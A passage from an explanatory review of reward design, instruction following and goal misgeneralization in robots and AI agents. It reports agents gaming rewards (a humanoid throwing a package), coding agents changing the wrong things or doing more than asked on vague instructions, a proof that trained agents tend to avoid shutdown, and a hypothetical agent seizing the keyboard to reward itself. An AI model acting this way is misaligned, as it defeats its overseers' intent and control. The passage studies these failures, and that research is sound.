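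The guarantee can fail if a time limit cuts the episode off after T steps, because the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains and depends on where the mug is at that moment. The guarantee also covers only the best possible policy, not whatever policy a robot has learned when training stops. Choosing a good potential also requires some knowledge of the task. The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, but if those values were known, there would be little need to train the robot.

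According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used simpler bonuses without the guarantee. One reason is probably that engineers often want a bonus to change the behaviour, for example to make a robot move more gently, and a potential-based bonus can't do that.

### What the author had in mind

Shaping shows that quite different reward formulas can lead to the same behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by describing all the changes to a reward that leave the optimal policies the same. Someone writing a reward usually has the opposite problem, which is that one formula is compatible with quite different intentions. Leaving something out of a reward has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, so −d gives the same number whether the table is empty or there is a vase or a child's hand in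 the way. But someone who tested the robot on an empty table may never have thought about vases.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats a written reward as evidence about the intended one. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly, staying on dirt paths where possible and off the grass. She writes a reward that works well in places with only dirt and grass. If the robot later comes across lava and follows the reward literally, it may drive straight into the lava.

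Their method assumes that the engineer probably chose a reward that led to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. The robot works out how much of each terrain it would cross there under the written weights w̃, and calls this list φ̃. It then judges how likely it is that she really meant some other weights w:

$$P(w\mid\tilde w)\propto\frac{\exp(\beta\,w^\top\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

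P(w) is the prior probability of the weights, and β reflects how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z̃(w) compares her choice with the other rewards she could have written. There was no lava in training, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero for every reward she might have written. The weight on lava therefore cancels out, and the robot learns nothing about it.

This uncertainty matters only if the robot's planning accounts for it. Suppose crossing lava might add +10, 0 or −10 to the score, with equal probability, and each step subtracts 1. A direct route takes five steps and crosses lava once, while a detour around the lava takes eight. The lava adds 0 on average, so the direct route has the better average score, −5 compared with −8. But the direct route scores −15 in the worst case, so a cautious robot takes the detour.

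In simulated grid worlds where lava covered 5% of the test map, robots that reasoned this way entered the lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. They did so even without a lava detector, when they received only 50 raw sensor readings for each square. Avoiding lava was harder when the engineer's reward relied on a classifier for dirt, grass and target, which could mistake lava for the target.

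Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the same caution would also make the robot avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. They expected that robots would need to ask the designer follow-up questions, an idea that *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) takes up. The method also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the intended one, and it has to solve a planning problem during inference, which takes a lot of computation in complicated environments. In the mug example, the method lets the robot respond sensibly to an unfamiliar vase, provided the robot can tell that the vase is unfamiliar.

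### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write the reward code. Eureka (2023) prompts a model for several reward functions, trains an agent on each, and keeps the best. It then gives the model statistics on each part of the reward and prompts it for improvements. RDA, by Lee and colleagues, also uses a model to analyze videos of the trained agents, describe what went wrong, and revise the code.

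On 12 simulated tabletop tasks, the average success rate was 90% with RDA's rewards and 87% with Eureka's, compared with 74% with detailed rewards written by human experts. On four harder tasks with a simulated humanoid, the success rate was 8% with the expert rewards, 42% with RDA's, and slightly higher with Eureka's. On these tasks, at least, the models wrote better rewards than the people who designed the benchmarks.

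Success didn't always mean following the instruction. In one task, the humanoid had to walk up to a package, stand behind it, keep in contact and push it to a target. Under Eureka's reward, it threw the package. Under an early reward from RDA, it got the package to the target every time, but by leaning its torso against it. RDA's model detected this in the video and multiplied the reward for forward movement by a measure of contact from both hands, so that pushing without both hands earned nothing. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rating for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68, against 0.28 for Eureka. The ratings came from another language model, and RDA had selected its rewards using similar judgements, so the ratings may be somewhat too high for RDA.

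*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines what goes wrong when a language model gets one attempt at writing a reward. In a grid world where an agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal, one generated reward gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. The other common fault was that the model misunderstood the environment's code, for example by mixing up the numbers that stand for actions. This fault disappeared when the prompt described the code fully.

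They addressed this with a short training run, followed by feedback on likely faults and another attempt. In the key-and-door task, average success was 2% with no added reward, 58% with a single attempt, 98% with revisions and 100% with a hand-written reward. In a task that involved crossing a gap in lava, every kind of added reward, including the hand-written one, did worse than none.

Much of the benefit seems to come from telling the model about common mistakes. In another key-finding task, success was 87% with the full feedback, 71% with only a fixed list of mistakes and the training statistics, and 12% with the statistics alone. Wang and colleagues also compared revising with single attempts that received the same advice, using three models on two tasks, and found no statistically reliable difference in any of the six comparisons.

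None of these generated rewards had to be potential-based, so they could change which policy was best. *medR* (2026), which concerns treatment decisions learned from patient records, found that reward code written directly by language models did worse than its own potential-based design. This is one comparison, and it favors the paper's own method, but it suggests that some of the older theory is still useful when a language model writes the reward.

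A person using such a system writes an instruction instead of a formula, and what "push" rules out depends on how the model interprets the word.

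## How do instructions in words become objectives, and what do they leave unsaid?

An instruction such as "put the mug on the coaster" can shape a robot's behaviour in two main ways. The policy can take the sentence as an input and learn which movements go with it. Alternatively, a second model can learn to judge whether a scene satisfies the sentence, and the robot practises until the judge approves. (Some systems first turn the sentence into a picture of the goal, which the robot then treats like a photograph.)

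### The sentence as an input

For a vision-language-action model (VLA), people steer a robot through many tasks and label each recording with an instruction. Training then makes the recorded movements as probable as possible under the policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{(s,c,a)}\log\pi(a\mid s,c)$$

Here s is the camera image, c is the instruction and a is the movement the person made. Suppose a mug stands on the left of the table and a bowl on the right, and half the recordings ask for the mug and half for the bowl. A policy that ignores the words can do no better than give each direction a probability of 0.5, which scores log 0.5 = −0.69 on the opening movement, while one that uses the words can get close to the maximum score of 0. If the table had held only the mug in every recording, the words would have made no difference to the score, and some VLAs do ignore their instructions.

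Instruction-tuned language models learn in a similar way from requests paired with good replies, but they predict words instead of movements. Nobody has to define success for either kind of model. The policy learns what people did in response to an instruction, including things the instruction didn't mention, such as setting the mug down gently. But it also adapts to the style of the labels. Xu and Wu point out that the language in robot datasets is much more repetitive than ordinary speech and consists mostly of short commands that name an action, an object and a destination.

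### A judge that learns from finished scenes

To reward an agent for following instructions, a programmer would normally have to write code that can check any scene against any sentence. Even "build an L-like shape from red blocks" has many correct answers, because the shape's position and direction can vary, as can the positions of the irrelevant blue blocks. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) introduced AGILE, a method that replaces this code with a model trained on examples of success, each a finished scene paired with the instruction it satisfies.

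In each round of training, the agent receives an instruction c and acts. After every step, the reward model D estimates the probability that the current scene s satisfies the instruction, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if D(c, s) is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The program stores the instruction and the scenes the agent reached. It then trains the reward model to distinguish the captioned examples, labeled as successes, from the stored scenes, labeled as failures. Meanwhile, the agent's policy is trained on the rewards by ordinary reinforcement learning.

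As the agent improves, more of the stored scenes are successes, and it can stop being rewarded for them. Suppose the robot learns to put the mug exactly in the centre of the coaster, as in 10% of the examples. If 5% of the stored scenes look like this, the best possible output for such a scene is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.05) = 0.67, and the robot earns its reward. Once 40% do, the output falls to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.40) = 0.2, and the robot earns nothing for doing the task correctly.

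AGILE therefore ranks the stored scenes by the reward model's output and discards the highest-ranked ones as probable successes. The best-performing version kept only the lowest 25% as failures. If 40 of 100 stored scenes are successes and the model ranks them above the rest, discarding the top 75 removes all the successes but also 35 real failures. Those probably include near misses, such as a mug that overhangs the coaster, which would have been the most useful for training. Bahdanau and colleagues recommend adjusting the discarded share for each task. When they discarded fewer scenes, training started faster but deteriorated after 100 to 200 million steps.

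The researchers tested AGILE in a small grid world with 990 possible instructions, such as putting a red circle north of a blue square. The agent succeeded 99.5% of the time. An agent that was given the true reward and also trained to predict it reached 99.9%, but without the prediction training it learned more slowly than AGILE's agent. The researchers suspect that AGILE's judge helped by being lenient at first, which gave the untrained agent something to learn from. AGILE did equally well on instructions it hadn't seen in training. However, the best results took more than 100,000 examples, and 8,000 gave a success rate of only 60%.

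The words themselves needed precise definitions. A block in the top right corner might or might not count as "north of" one in the bottom left. The researchers arbitrarily decided that it had to be in the square immediately above. The agent had to work this out from the captioned scenes, which supplied part of the meaning that the sentence left out.

A separate judge is also useful when the agent's circumstances change. After training, the researchers made all the red squares immovable, and success on instructions that mentioned them dropped from 98% to 52%. The agent had to find new ways to arrange the blocks, but "north of" still meant the same thing, so the same judge still worked. Further practice with it raised success to 69.3%.

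In a harder task, the agent had to build shapes from blocks, and nobody wrote a reward function for it. There were 36 instructions and 390 million correct scenes. The judge learned from 100,000 of those scenes. People checked 200 attempts and found the right shape in 58% of them. The agent succeeded 92% of the time with four blocks, but only 24% when four blocks of another colour were in the way.

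### Vision-language models as judges

AGILE had to learn every word from scratch, whereas vision-language models already have broad knowledge of how words relate to images. Developers can ask such a model to score a robot's progress, or train it further to do so. The model needs to learn what failure looks like, and *Dream2Reward* (2026) surveys several systems that turn recordings of successes into examples of failure. RoboReward changes the labels on recordings and cuts the recordings short, while ReWiND plays them backwards. A video of a mug reaching a coaster becomes a failure if the instruction is changed to "put the bowl on the coaster", and a partial success if the video stops halfway. *Dream2Reward*'s own method learns from successes alone. It predicts how the scene should change at each step and scores the robot by how closely the real change matches the prediction.

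These judges have weaknesses that a formula such as −d doesn't. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) observes that the scores of general vision-language models don't change smoothly from one moment to the next and aren't numerically calibrated. This matters little for checking whether the mug is on the coaster, but it can mislead a robot that learns from small differences in the score. Models trained on large robot datasets score more accurately, but can misjudge a scene that looks different but means the same thing. Wording is another source of error. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines reward models that give contradictory scores to the same attempt when somebody paraphrases the instruction. A robot could therefore learn different behavior depending on how a person words the same wish.

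### What people leave out

Xu and Wu studied how people naturally give instructions by showing 50 participants demonstrations of 15 tasks and asking them to write what they would tell another person to do. The researchers broke each task into events, each with an action, an object and a destination, and checked how much of this information each of the 750 instructions contained.

Suppose a robot's task is to put a mug on a coaster and a spoon in a drawer. These are two events, each with an action, an object and a destination, so the task has six components. "Put these away" covers four of them, because it states the actions and refers to the objects but gives no destinations. It names only the actions directly, since the robot has to look at the table to see what "these" are. It also mentions only one manipulation, although the task requires two.

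| Average for each instruction | Single-event tasks | Tasks with three or more events |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 9.1 | 15.8 |
| Share of components stated | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Share of components named directly | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| Manipulations mentioned per event | 1.00 | 0.21 |

In longer tasks, people still stated most of what mattered, but they more often left the listener to work out which objects they meant and what the separate steps were.

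Xu and Wu then tested three robot policies on 120 simulated tasks, with ten attempts at each task for each kind of wording. A language model, not the participants, wrote the instructions. It followed the patterns the researchers had found, which let them change one feature at a time. With fully explicit commands, the strongest policy, π0.5, succeeded in 38.0% of attempts. The table shows how many percentage points its success rate fell with each change.

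| Change to the explicit command | Example | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Describe things by their place in the scene | "Put the thing by the kettle on the coaster" | 2.8 |
| State the outcome instead of the action | "The mug should be on the coaster" | 4.5 |
| Leave out the objects and destinations | "Put things away" | 11.1 |
| State only the intent | "I want to protect the table" | 15.2 |
| Group several manipulations | "Put the mug and the glass on the tray" | 7.6 |
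| Describe a whole set of objects | "Put all the crockery on the tray" | 10.4 |

The last two rows cover only the 54 and 50 tasks for which such wording made sense. These tasks were harder, and explicit commands succeeded only about 23.5% of the time. In relative terms, describing a whole set therefore reduced the robot's successes by about 44%, slightly more than the 40% reduction from stating only the intent. People describe whole sets more often as tasks grow.

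Even with complete information, many failures had nothing to do with what the words meant. Giving the same explicit commands one at a time instead of all at once raised the success rate of another policy, π0-FAST, from 8.2% to 19.5%. Returning the arm to its starting position between commands added a further 11.8 percentage points for π0.5.

### Outcomes in words

"The mug should be on the coaster" falls somewhere between a command and a success example. Like a photograph of the finished scene, it describes the result but not how to reach it. Unlike the photograph, it leaves out details such as the lamp and the angle of the mug's handle.

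This wording reduced the robot's successes by only about an eighth, which suggests that an outcome usually makes the action fairly obvious. If the mug is on the table and should be on the coaster, the robot has to move it. An intent such as protecting the table is harder, because the robot must first decide what the finished scene should look like. The amount of missing information doesn't fully explain the difference. By Xu and Wu's count, stating only the intent leaves out as many components as omitting the objects and destinations, yet the robot lost 15.2 points instead of 11.1.

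People sometimes state a task's purpose instead of its outcome. Participants often described the result when a simple rule covered the whole task, but when a single phrase summed up the task's purpose, they more often gave only that phrase. An outcome described in words, like one shown in a photograph, doesn't rule out breaking a vase along the way unless the speaker thinks to add "without touching the vase".

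### Literal and sensible readings

A human helper wouldn't need to be told about the vase. Programmers have long wanted computers to fill in such gaps. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* recalls an old computer with a command called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean", which tried to work out what the user had meant after an error and was right surprisingly often. In 2017, Davey's *How to Design AIs That Understand What Humans Want* still described systems that wrote programs from examples as literalists that didn't consider the user's intentions.

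Language models may be able to work out some of what an instruction leaves unsaid. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that because people write documents to achieve their goals, a model that learns to predict the next word can infer things about the writer. An instruction also has a writer, so a model might infer that someone who asks for a mug on a coaster would rather not have a vase broken in the process.

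Rohin Shah's *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019) proposes building AI systems around this kind of interpretation. In one version, which he calls a goal-conditioned policy with common sense, people would set goals in ordinary language and the system would interpret them pragmatically. It wouldn't stop people from giving it a new goal, even though the change would keep it from achieving the current one, because it would know that they don't want to be stopped. The robot that locks the kitchen door to protect its mug lacks this common sense. Shah suggests that such a system could follow human norms, which most people seem to infer quite accurately and which are probably much easier to learn than human values.

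Shah hopes sensible interpretation can be part of how this system reasons, but he doesn't claim to know how to build it. One could describe the system as maximizing a goal, such as following orders without doing anything people would reliably call crazy. Shah resists that description because it suggests that the slightest mistake in the goal would lead to disaster.

In the replies, one commenter was roughly as pessimistic about systems with explicit goals as about systems without them. The commenter argued that researchers already have a body of theory about agents that pursue goals, and that such agents are efficient without extra work, so competition might push developers back towards them. An agent that keeps relying on people also inherits their weaknesses, including susceptibility to manipulation. Shah answered that a system that might cause a catastrophe is less efficient than it looks,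 and that an explicit goal would also have to come from people. The commenter replied that the goal could come from an idealized version of people, whereas real people might become corrupted before they could defer to that version.

Another commenter asked, about a related approach, how anyone could ensure that an AI had the goal of giving people what they want, and not a proxy that diverges from it in new situations. Shah thought this was a reasonable criticism. This also seems to be the more serious problem for common-sense interpretation, since a model can know what people want without pursuing it, as in the house of cards example.

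### Choosing a goal the system already understands

Seth Herd, in *Goals selected from learned knowledge*, tries to close this gap by letting a system learn about the world first and then choosing one of the concepts it has learned as its goal. He compares this to explaining kindness to an alien. If you showed it many examples of people helping each other, it might conclude that you meant something like charity. If you could read its mind, you could wait until it thought of kindness and signal "that!", and if you shared a language, you could just use the word.

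For some systems, an operator would activate a concept in the network, check as well as possible that it was active, and then strengthen the connections from that concept to the part of the network that assigns value. For an agent built on a language model, developers would state the goal in words and check the agent's written reasoning. *Natural language alignment* similarly proposes giving a model the research literature on alignment and telling it to be aligned in the sense the researchers are trying to express.

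One reader objected that training on human feedback may already select goals from what a model has learned. Herd agreed, but said those goals could be poorly specified. Another reader pointed out that knowing about a goal differs from caring about it. A child may know that hitting is bad because his mother told him, but he cares only because he is attached to her. Herd replied that parents can only suggest goals, whereas developers could edit the network so that the goal matters to it. A third reader noted that existing methods for steering models this way succeed only about 70% of the time on unfamiliar behaviour. Herd accepted that they aren't yet safe enough, and proposed practising on systems less capable than people.

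He also admits that a concept may work well now but not fit very different circumstances, and that its meaning can shift if the network keeps learning. For instance, a network might recognize mugs by their handles, which works until someone asks for a cup without one. This is partly why he prefers modest goals, such as doing what people mean and checking with them, to the goal of promoting human flourishing.

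Using words also creates a problem of its own, because an agent whose goal is to receive the message "you did what we wanted" could take over the keyboard and send the message to itself. A system that had learned to connect language with the world might recognize that seizing the keyboard doesn't satisfy anyone, and so isn't what the words meant. But its designers would still have to make sure that it pursued what the message describes instead of the message itself.

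### Ask or guess?

An agent that isn't sure what a person means can ask. Whether it should depends on how likely it is to guess wrong and how bad a mistake would be. Suppose there are two mugs on the table and a robot is 80% sure which one its owner wants. If a wrong guess loses 10 points and asking a question loses 1, guessing loses 0.2 × 10 = 2 points on average, so the robot should ask. At 95% certainty, guessing loses only 0.5 points on average, so the robot should guess. But if a wrong guess would break an heirloom and lose 100 points, guessing loses 5 points on average even at 95% certainty, so the robot should ask.

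*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people working together on a task rarely asked about ambiguous wording, even when it led to wasted effort later, while language models sometimes asked.

A model may also detect an ambiguity without asking about it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who was the president?" without a year. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified about 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply given the questions, the models typically answered more than 95% of the time, and even the Claude models, which asked the most, sought clarification on at most about 5% of the ambiguous ones. The models asked for clarification even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5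 Sonnet. Most also called many clear questions ambiguous, so the first result may overstate their ability to detect ambiguity.

More recent agents also guess at details that instructions leave out. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested three research agents, which search the web and write reports, on questions with details such as dates, places and technical terms removed. Most often, the agents did not flag that anything was missing. When they did, they usually stated an assumption and continued. The reports met less of the original need, but their citations were about as accurate as before, so a reader could easily mistake a well-supported answer to a different question for the right one.

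Guessing what an instruction means is more dangerous when an agent can delete things. For *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), Ji, Zhang and colleagues wrote 2,208 instructions for maintaining software systems, based on 69 tasks. They varied how clearly each instruction stated the action, how clearly it identified the target and how much damage a mistake could do. Across five combinations of model and software, the agents acted on between 48% and 83% of the instructions. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, the agents changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary.

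How precisely the instruction identified its target mattered most. When the instruction named the target exactly, 67.9% of the agents' actions were correct and went no further than they should. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one" where several things were old, only 8.6% were. The possible damage made almost no difference to whether agents acted. They acted on 65.5% of the instructions when a mistake would have been contained and on 64.0% when it could have spread through a shared system, although by the heirloom calculation they should have been much more careful in the second case.

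How often agents asked depended on both the model and the program running it. DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% of runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% or 44.5%, depending on the program. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in its maker's program but only 10.5% in another. Ji and colleagues suspect that its maker's program makes asking an obvious option. Agents asked more often as the target became less clear, but vaguer statements of the action didn't have the same steady effect. They think this is because an agent that sees three old branches can ask which one to delete, whereas an agent given a vague wish has no definite question to ask.

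### Learning to ask useful questions

Telling a model to ask when unsure doesn't work well. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that with prompting alone, models either asked about everything or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. They therefore trained a model with a reward for useful questions, which measures how much the user's reply helps to predict the right answer:

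$$\text{gain}=\log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{with reply})-\log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{without reply})$$

If the reply to "Which mug?" raises the probability of the right answer from 0.5 to 0.95, the gain is log(0.95/0.5) ≈ 0.64. If the reply to "Could you tell me more?" leaves the probability at 0.5, the gain is zero. The model also gets a separate bonus or penalty that depends on whether the request was ambiguous, so it learns when not to ask.

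Other training methods have produced agents that ask more often or more efficiently. *CLEAT* (2026) reports an agent that asked questions in response to 85.6% of vague instructions. Across both vague and clear instructions, it judged correctly whether a question was needed in about 84% of cases. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a trained model matched GPT-5's results on vague software tasks with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1, by favouring questions that were relevant to the task and that the simulated user could answer. So the reluctance to ask comes at least partly from training, and developers can reduce it.

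Asking questions helps much less with rules that nobody has mentioned. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models in four different programs on 48 computer tasks. Each task had seven versions, one with complete instructions and six with something vague or missing. With complete instructions, agents finished the task without breaking any rules in 76.5% of runs. When the instructions didn't say what the result should be, this fell to 12.5%. When they left out what the agent wasn't allowed to do, agents finished about as often as with complete instructions, but every one that finished broke a rule.

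That zero is partly due to the test's design, which required agents to obey rules that the request never stated. But people leave out such rules too, as with the vase. Across all the incomplete versions, agents asked a question in only about 14% of runs. Huang and colleagues estimated that if each of those questions had led to complete instructions, success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% where the desired result was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2% where the rules were missing. An agent has an obvious reason to ask when it doesn't know what result the person wants, but it can put the mug on the coaster as told without ever considering the vase.

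## If the specification was correct in training, does the agent learn the intended goal?

An agent can learn an unintended goal even if the specification was correct in training, because several goals can require the same behaviour in the situations it meets there. In the earlier example, the coaster never left the right-hand edge of the table, so pushing the mug to the coaster and pushing it to the edge earn the same reward, produce the same photographs and satisfy the same instruction.

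The goals that remain possible after training form what *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* calls the training-compatible goal set. It contains every reward function θ under which the trained agent's action is the best one available in each state it visited during training:

$$G_T=\{\theta:\ \pi(s)\in\arg\max_a Q_\theta(s,a)\ \text{ for every } s\in S_{\text{train}}\}$$

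This set is usually very large. Suppose the mug and the coaster can each be in ten places, which makes 100 combinations. If the coaster stayed in place 10 throughout training, the robot encountered at most ten of them. A reward function can assign any values to the other 90 and still belong to the set. One member rewards a mug on the coaster wherever the coaster is, another rewards a mug in place 10, and a third rewards keeping the mug away from any coaster that has moved. More training with the coaster in place 10 doesn't rule out any of these.

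*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if two objectives have the same best policies in every training situation but very different ones elsewhere, training can produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong objective. The proof doesn't establish how likely this is. According to Shah and colleagues, that depends on chance, such as the random numbers a network starts with, and on inductive biases. These biases make some kinds of solution easier for the network and training method to find and, like chance, are unrelated to what the person meant.

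### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration is the coin experiment mentioned earlier, which used CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a program generates the levels. The agent starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and scores only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10 points. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places the agents could reach. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This happened in all ten training runs.

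An agent that runs to the end of the level could have learned to move right or to go to the wall, so the researchers built a wall it could pass through. The agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, and having a coin in view made no significant difference to those estimates. The same agent had therefore learned two different wrong goals, with its actions directed at moving right and its reward estimates tied to the wall.

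The coin may still have attracted the agent slightly. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see coins would have. But when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent scored almost the same whether or not the coin was visible.

A little variety in training fixed most of the problem with the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. In Shah and colleagues' version, agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could collect coins anywhere. Variety helped less in a maze. Agents trained with cheese in the top right corner kept heading for that corner, and they still did so to some extent when the training cheese had been scattered over a fairly wide region around it.

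An agent can learn the wrong goal even if it only partly coincides with the right one in training. In another maze, agents used keys to open chests and earned reward only for the chests. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys the agents found limited how many chests they could open. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn substitute goals like this because the substitutes are simpler than the intended goal or give more frequent feedback.

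Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in an agent that nobody had designed to show one. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that bot too. It kept following even though it could observe the penalty it received at each wrong sphere, and it scored far worse than an agent moving at random.

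The failure can also happen while the agent is still learning. Shah and colleagues let an agent learn without interruption in a world where trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. While the agent was still clumsy, chopping faster always brought more reward. By the time it was good at chopping, it had cut down nearly every tree, and it went through a long period of almost no reward before it learned to leave some standing. Shah and colleagues point out that they deliberately constructed many of their examples, which show that the failure can happen but give little evidence of how common it is.

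### Which goal does the agent settle on?

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* assumes that an agent is equally likely to have any goal in the training-compatible set. Its proof that trained agents are likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation relies on this assumption. Experiments suggest that agents are much more likely to learn some of these goals than others.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which suggests it had learned to seek yellow things.

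Brown and Young (2026) studied such choices more systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained many of the agents in a second stage with a different object, and tested every agent in 276 kinds of maze, each with a different pair of objects.

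The agents chose fairly consistently, although their training hadn't specified how to choose between two objects. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent, and for about 90% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what happened with the yellow gem. So apparently neither feature matters more in general, and which one does probably depends on the particular shapes, colours and network.

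Agents also continued to value the features of their first goal after a second stage of training in which those features earned no reward. If the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value it more and learned less about the features that were new. A robot that has learned to fetch red blocks and then trains to fetch a red mug may therefore mostly learn to value red. Reversing the order of two stages could change the agent's final preferences considerably.

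Brown and Young built a small model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, including for kinds of training it wasn't fitted to. This is progress, but every object in the agent's world has only a colour and a shape. With real objects, somebody would first have to guess which features a robot might learn to prefer.

### Giving rare situations more weight

A few informative situations may not be enough, because training never finds a perfect policy. Suppose a perfect delivery scores 1, and the coaster is away from the right-hand edge in 1% of practice rounds. A robot that always pushes the mug to the right can still average 0.99. If training stops within 0.02 of the best possible average, it may produce that robot. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this.

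Their remedy is to judge a policy by its worst shortfall, or regret, instead of its average score. For a table layout x, the regret is

$$G(\pi;x)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';x)-V(\pi;x)$$

where V is the expected return. With the coaster on the left, a robot that always pushes right has a regret of 1. A second program chooses practice layouts to make the regret as large as possible, so it keeps moving the coaster to the left until the robot learns to follow it. The researchers prove that a policy within 0.02 of the best on this measure falls at most 0.02 short under any mix of layouts, as long as it can see which layout it is in.

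One experiment compared regret-based training with ordinary training on random layouts in three mouse-and-maze worlds. Ordinary training produced the wrong goal in two of them unless about 10% of the training layouts distinguished that goal from the right one. In the third, 1% was enough. In the maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, every regret-based method worked at 1%, and some worked with even fewer such layouts.

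The practical methods fell short of the theory in the world with keys and chests. Calculating regret requires the best possible score, which the methods had to estimate from the agent's own attempts. Good attempts were rare in the layouts that mattered, and one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training. When the researchers supplied the true best score, that method did well.

The method also needs layouts that reveal the problem and a reward that is correct in them. One version, which could edit layouts, found the right goal even when none of the original layouts distinguished the goals. This worked only if its edits could create layouts that did, so somebody still had to make the cheese movable. Shah and colleagues think this is the central difficulty, because many features of the world stay fixed throughout training without anyone noticing. They imagine an assistant that learned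 to book restaurant tables for its user before the pandemic and keeps booking them after it starts.

### When the scene gives the instruction away

Robots that take instructions in words can learn the wrong goal in the same way as a game agent that learns to reach the end of the level because the coin is always there. People usually record robot data by repeating one task many times in one scene. If the instruction is almost always "open the cabinet" when a cabinet is in view, the robot can learn to open cabinets without using the instruction.

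Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, show how little this costs in training. Let s be the camera image, c the instruction and a the movement. The most that a policy can gain in average log-probability by using the words is the information they share with the movement once the image is known:

$$I(c;a\mid s)=H(c\mid s)-H(c\mid a,s)\le H(c\mid s)$$

H(c | s) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. It is 0.69 for the table described earlier, where the instruction is for the mug in half the recordings and for the bowl in the other half. If the instruction is for the mug in 98% of recordings, the uncertainty falls to 0.10, and training provides almost no signal to correct a policy that ignores its instructions.

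Lian and colleagues tested how much the instructions mattered by training a VLA without them. On 24 simulated tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with instructions. They got similar results on three parts of LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. In those parts, each scene was paired with one task.

The fourth part, LIBERO-Goal, has ten tasks that all start from the same scene. Without instructions, success fell from 97.4% to 9.8%, about what a robot would get by picking one of the ten tasks at random. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the same drop, from 95.8% to 9.2%, in a much smaller policy with no vision-language model. It also found that removing the instructions slightly improved results on a different benchmark where the scene identified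 the task.

If a model does well without instructions, they weren't necessary, but a model trained with instructions may still use them. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *When Vision Overrides Language* by removing the instructions given to already trained VLAs. The models relied on instructions to very different degrees. Without them, average success on LIBERO fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5 and from 94.2% to 18.5% for π0.

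Fang and colleagues then built LIBERO-CF, a test that gives models new instructions in familiar scenes. π0.5 carried out the new instruction in 13.2% of attempts and did the scene's old task in 60.9%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 0.4% and 78.6%. In one group of scenes, removing the object that the old task used raised the average success rate of three models from 20% to 40%. The models could therefore follow some of these instructions when they couldn't do the old task instead.

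### When the instruction selects a familiar movement

A VLA can also respond to the words and still do the wrong thing. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (September 2026) describe one such failure, which they call instruction-action binding. Each instruction in the training data appears with only a narrow range of movements, so a policy can learn to treat the sentence as a label for a movement. It then uses the camera to carry out that movement accurately, without checking whether it suits the scene.

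Researchers changed scenes or instructions in 381 trials with π0.5 and compared what the robot did with what it had learned. In 69% of trials, it repeated the original task, did another task from its training or combined parts of familiar ones. In 27%, it did what the change required, or nearly did, and in 4% its movement was incoherent. Excluding changes that left the familiar movement acceptable, the share of familiar behaviour was 87%.

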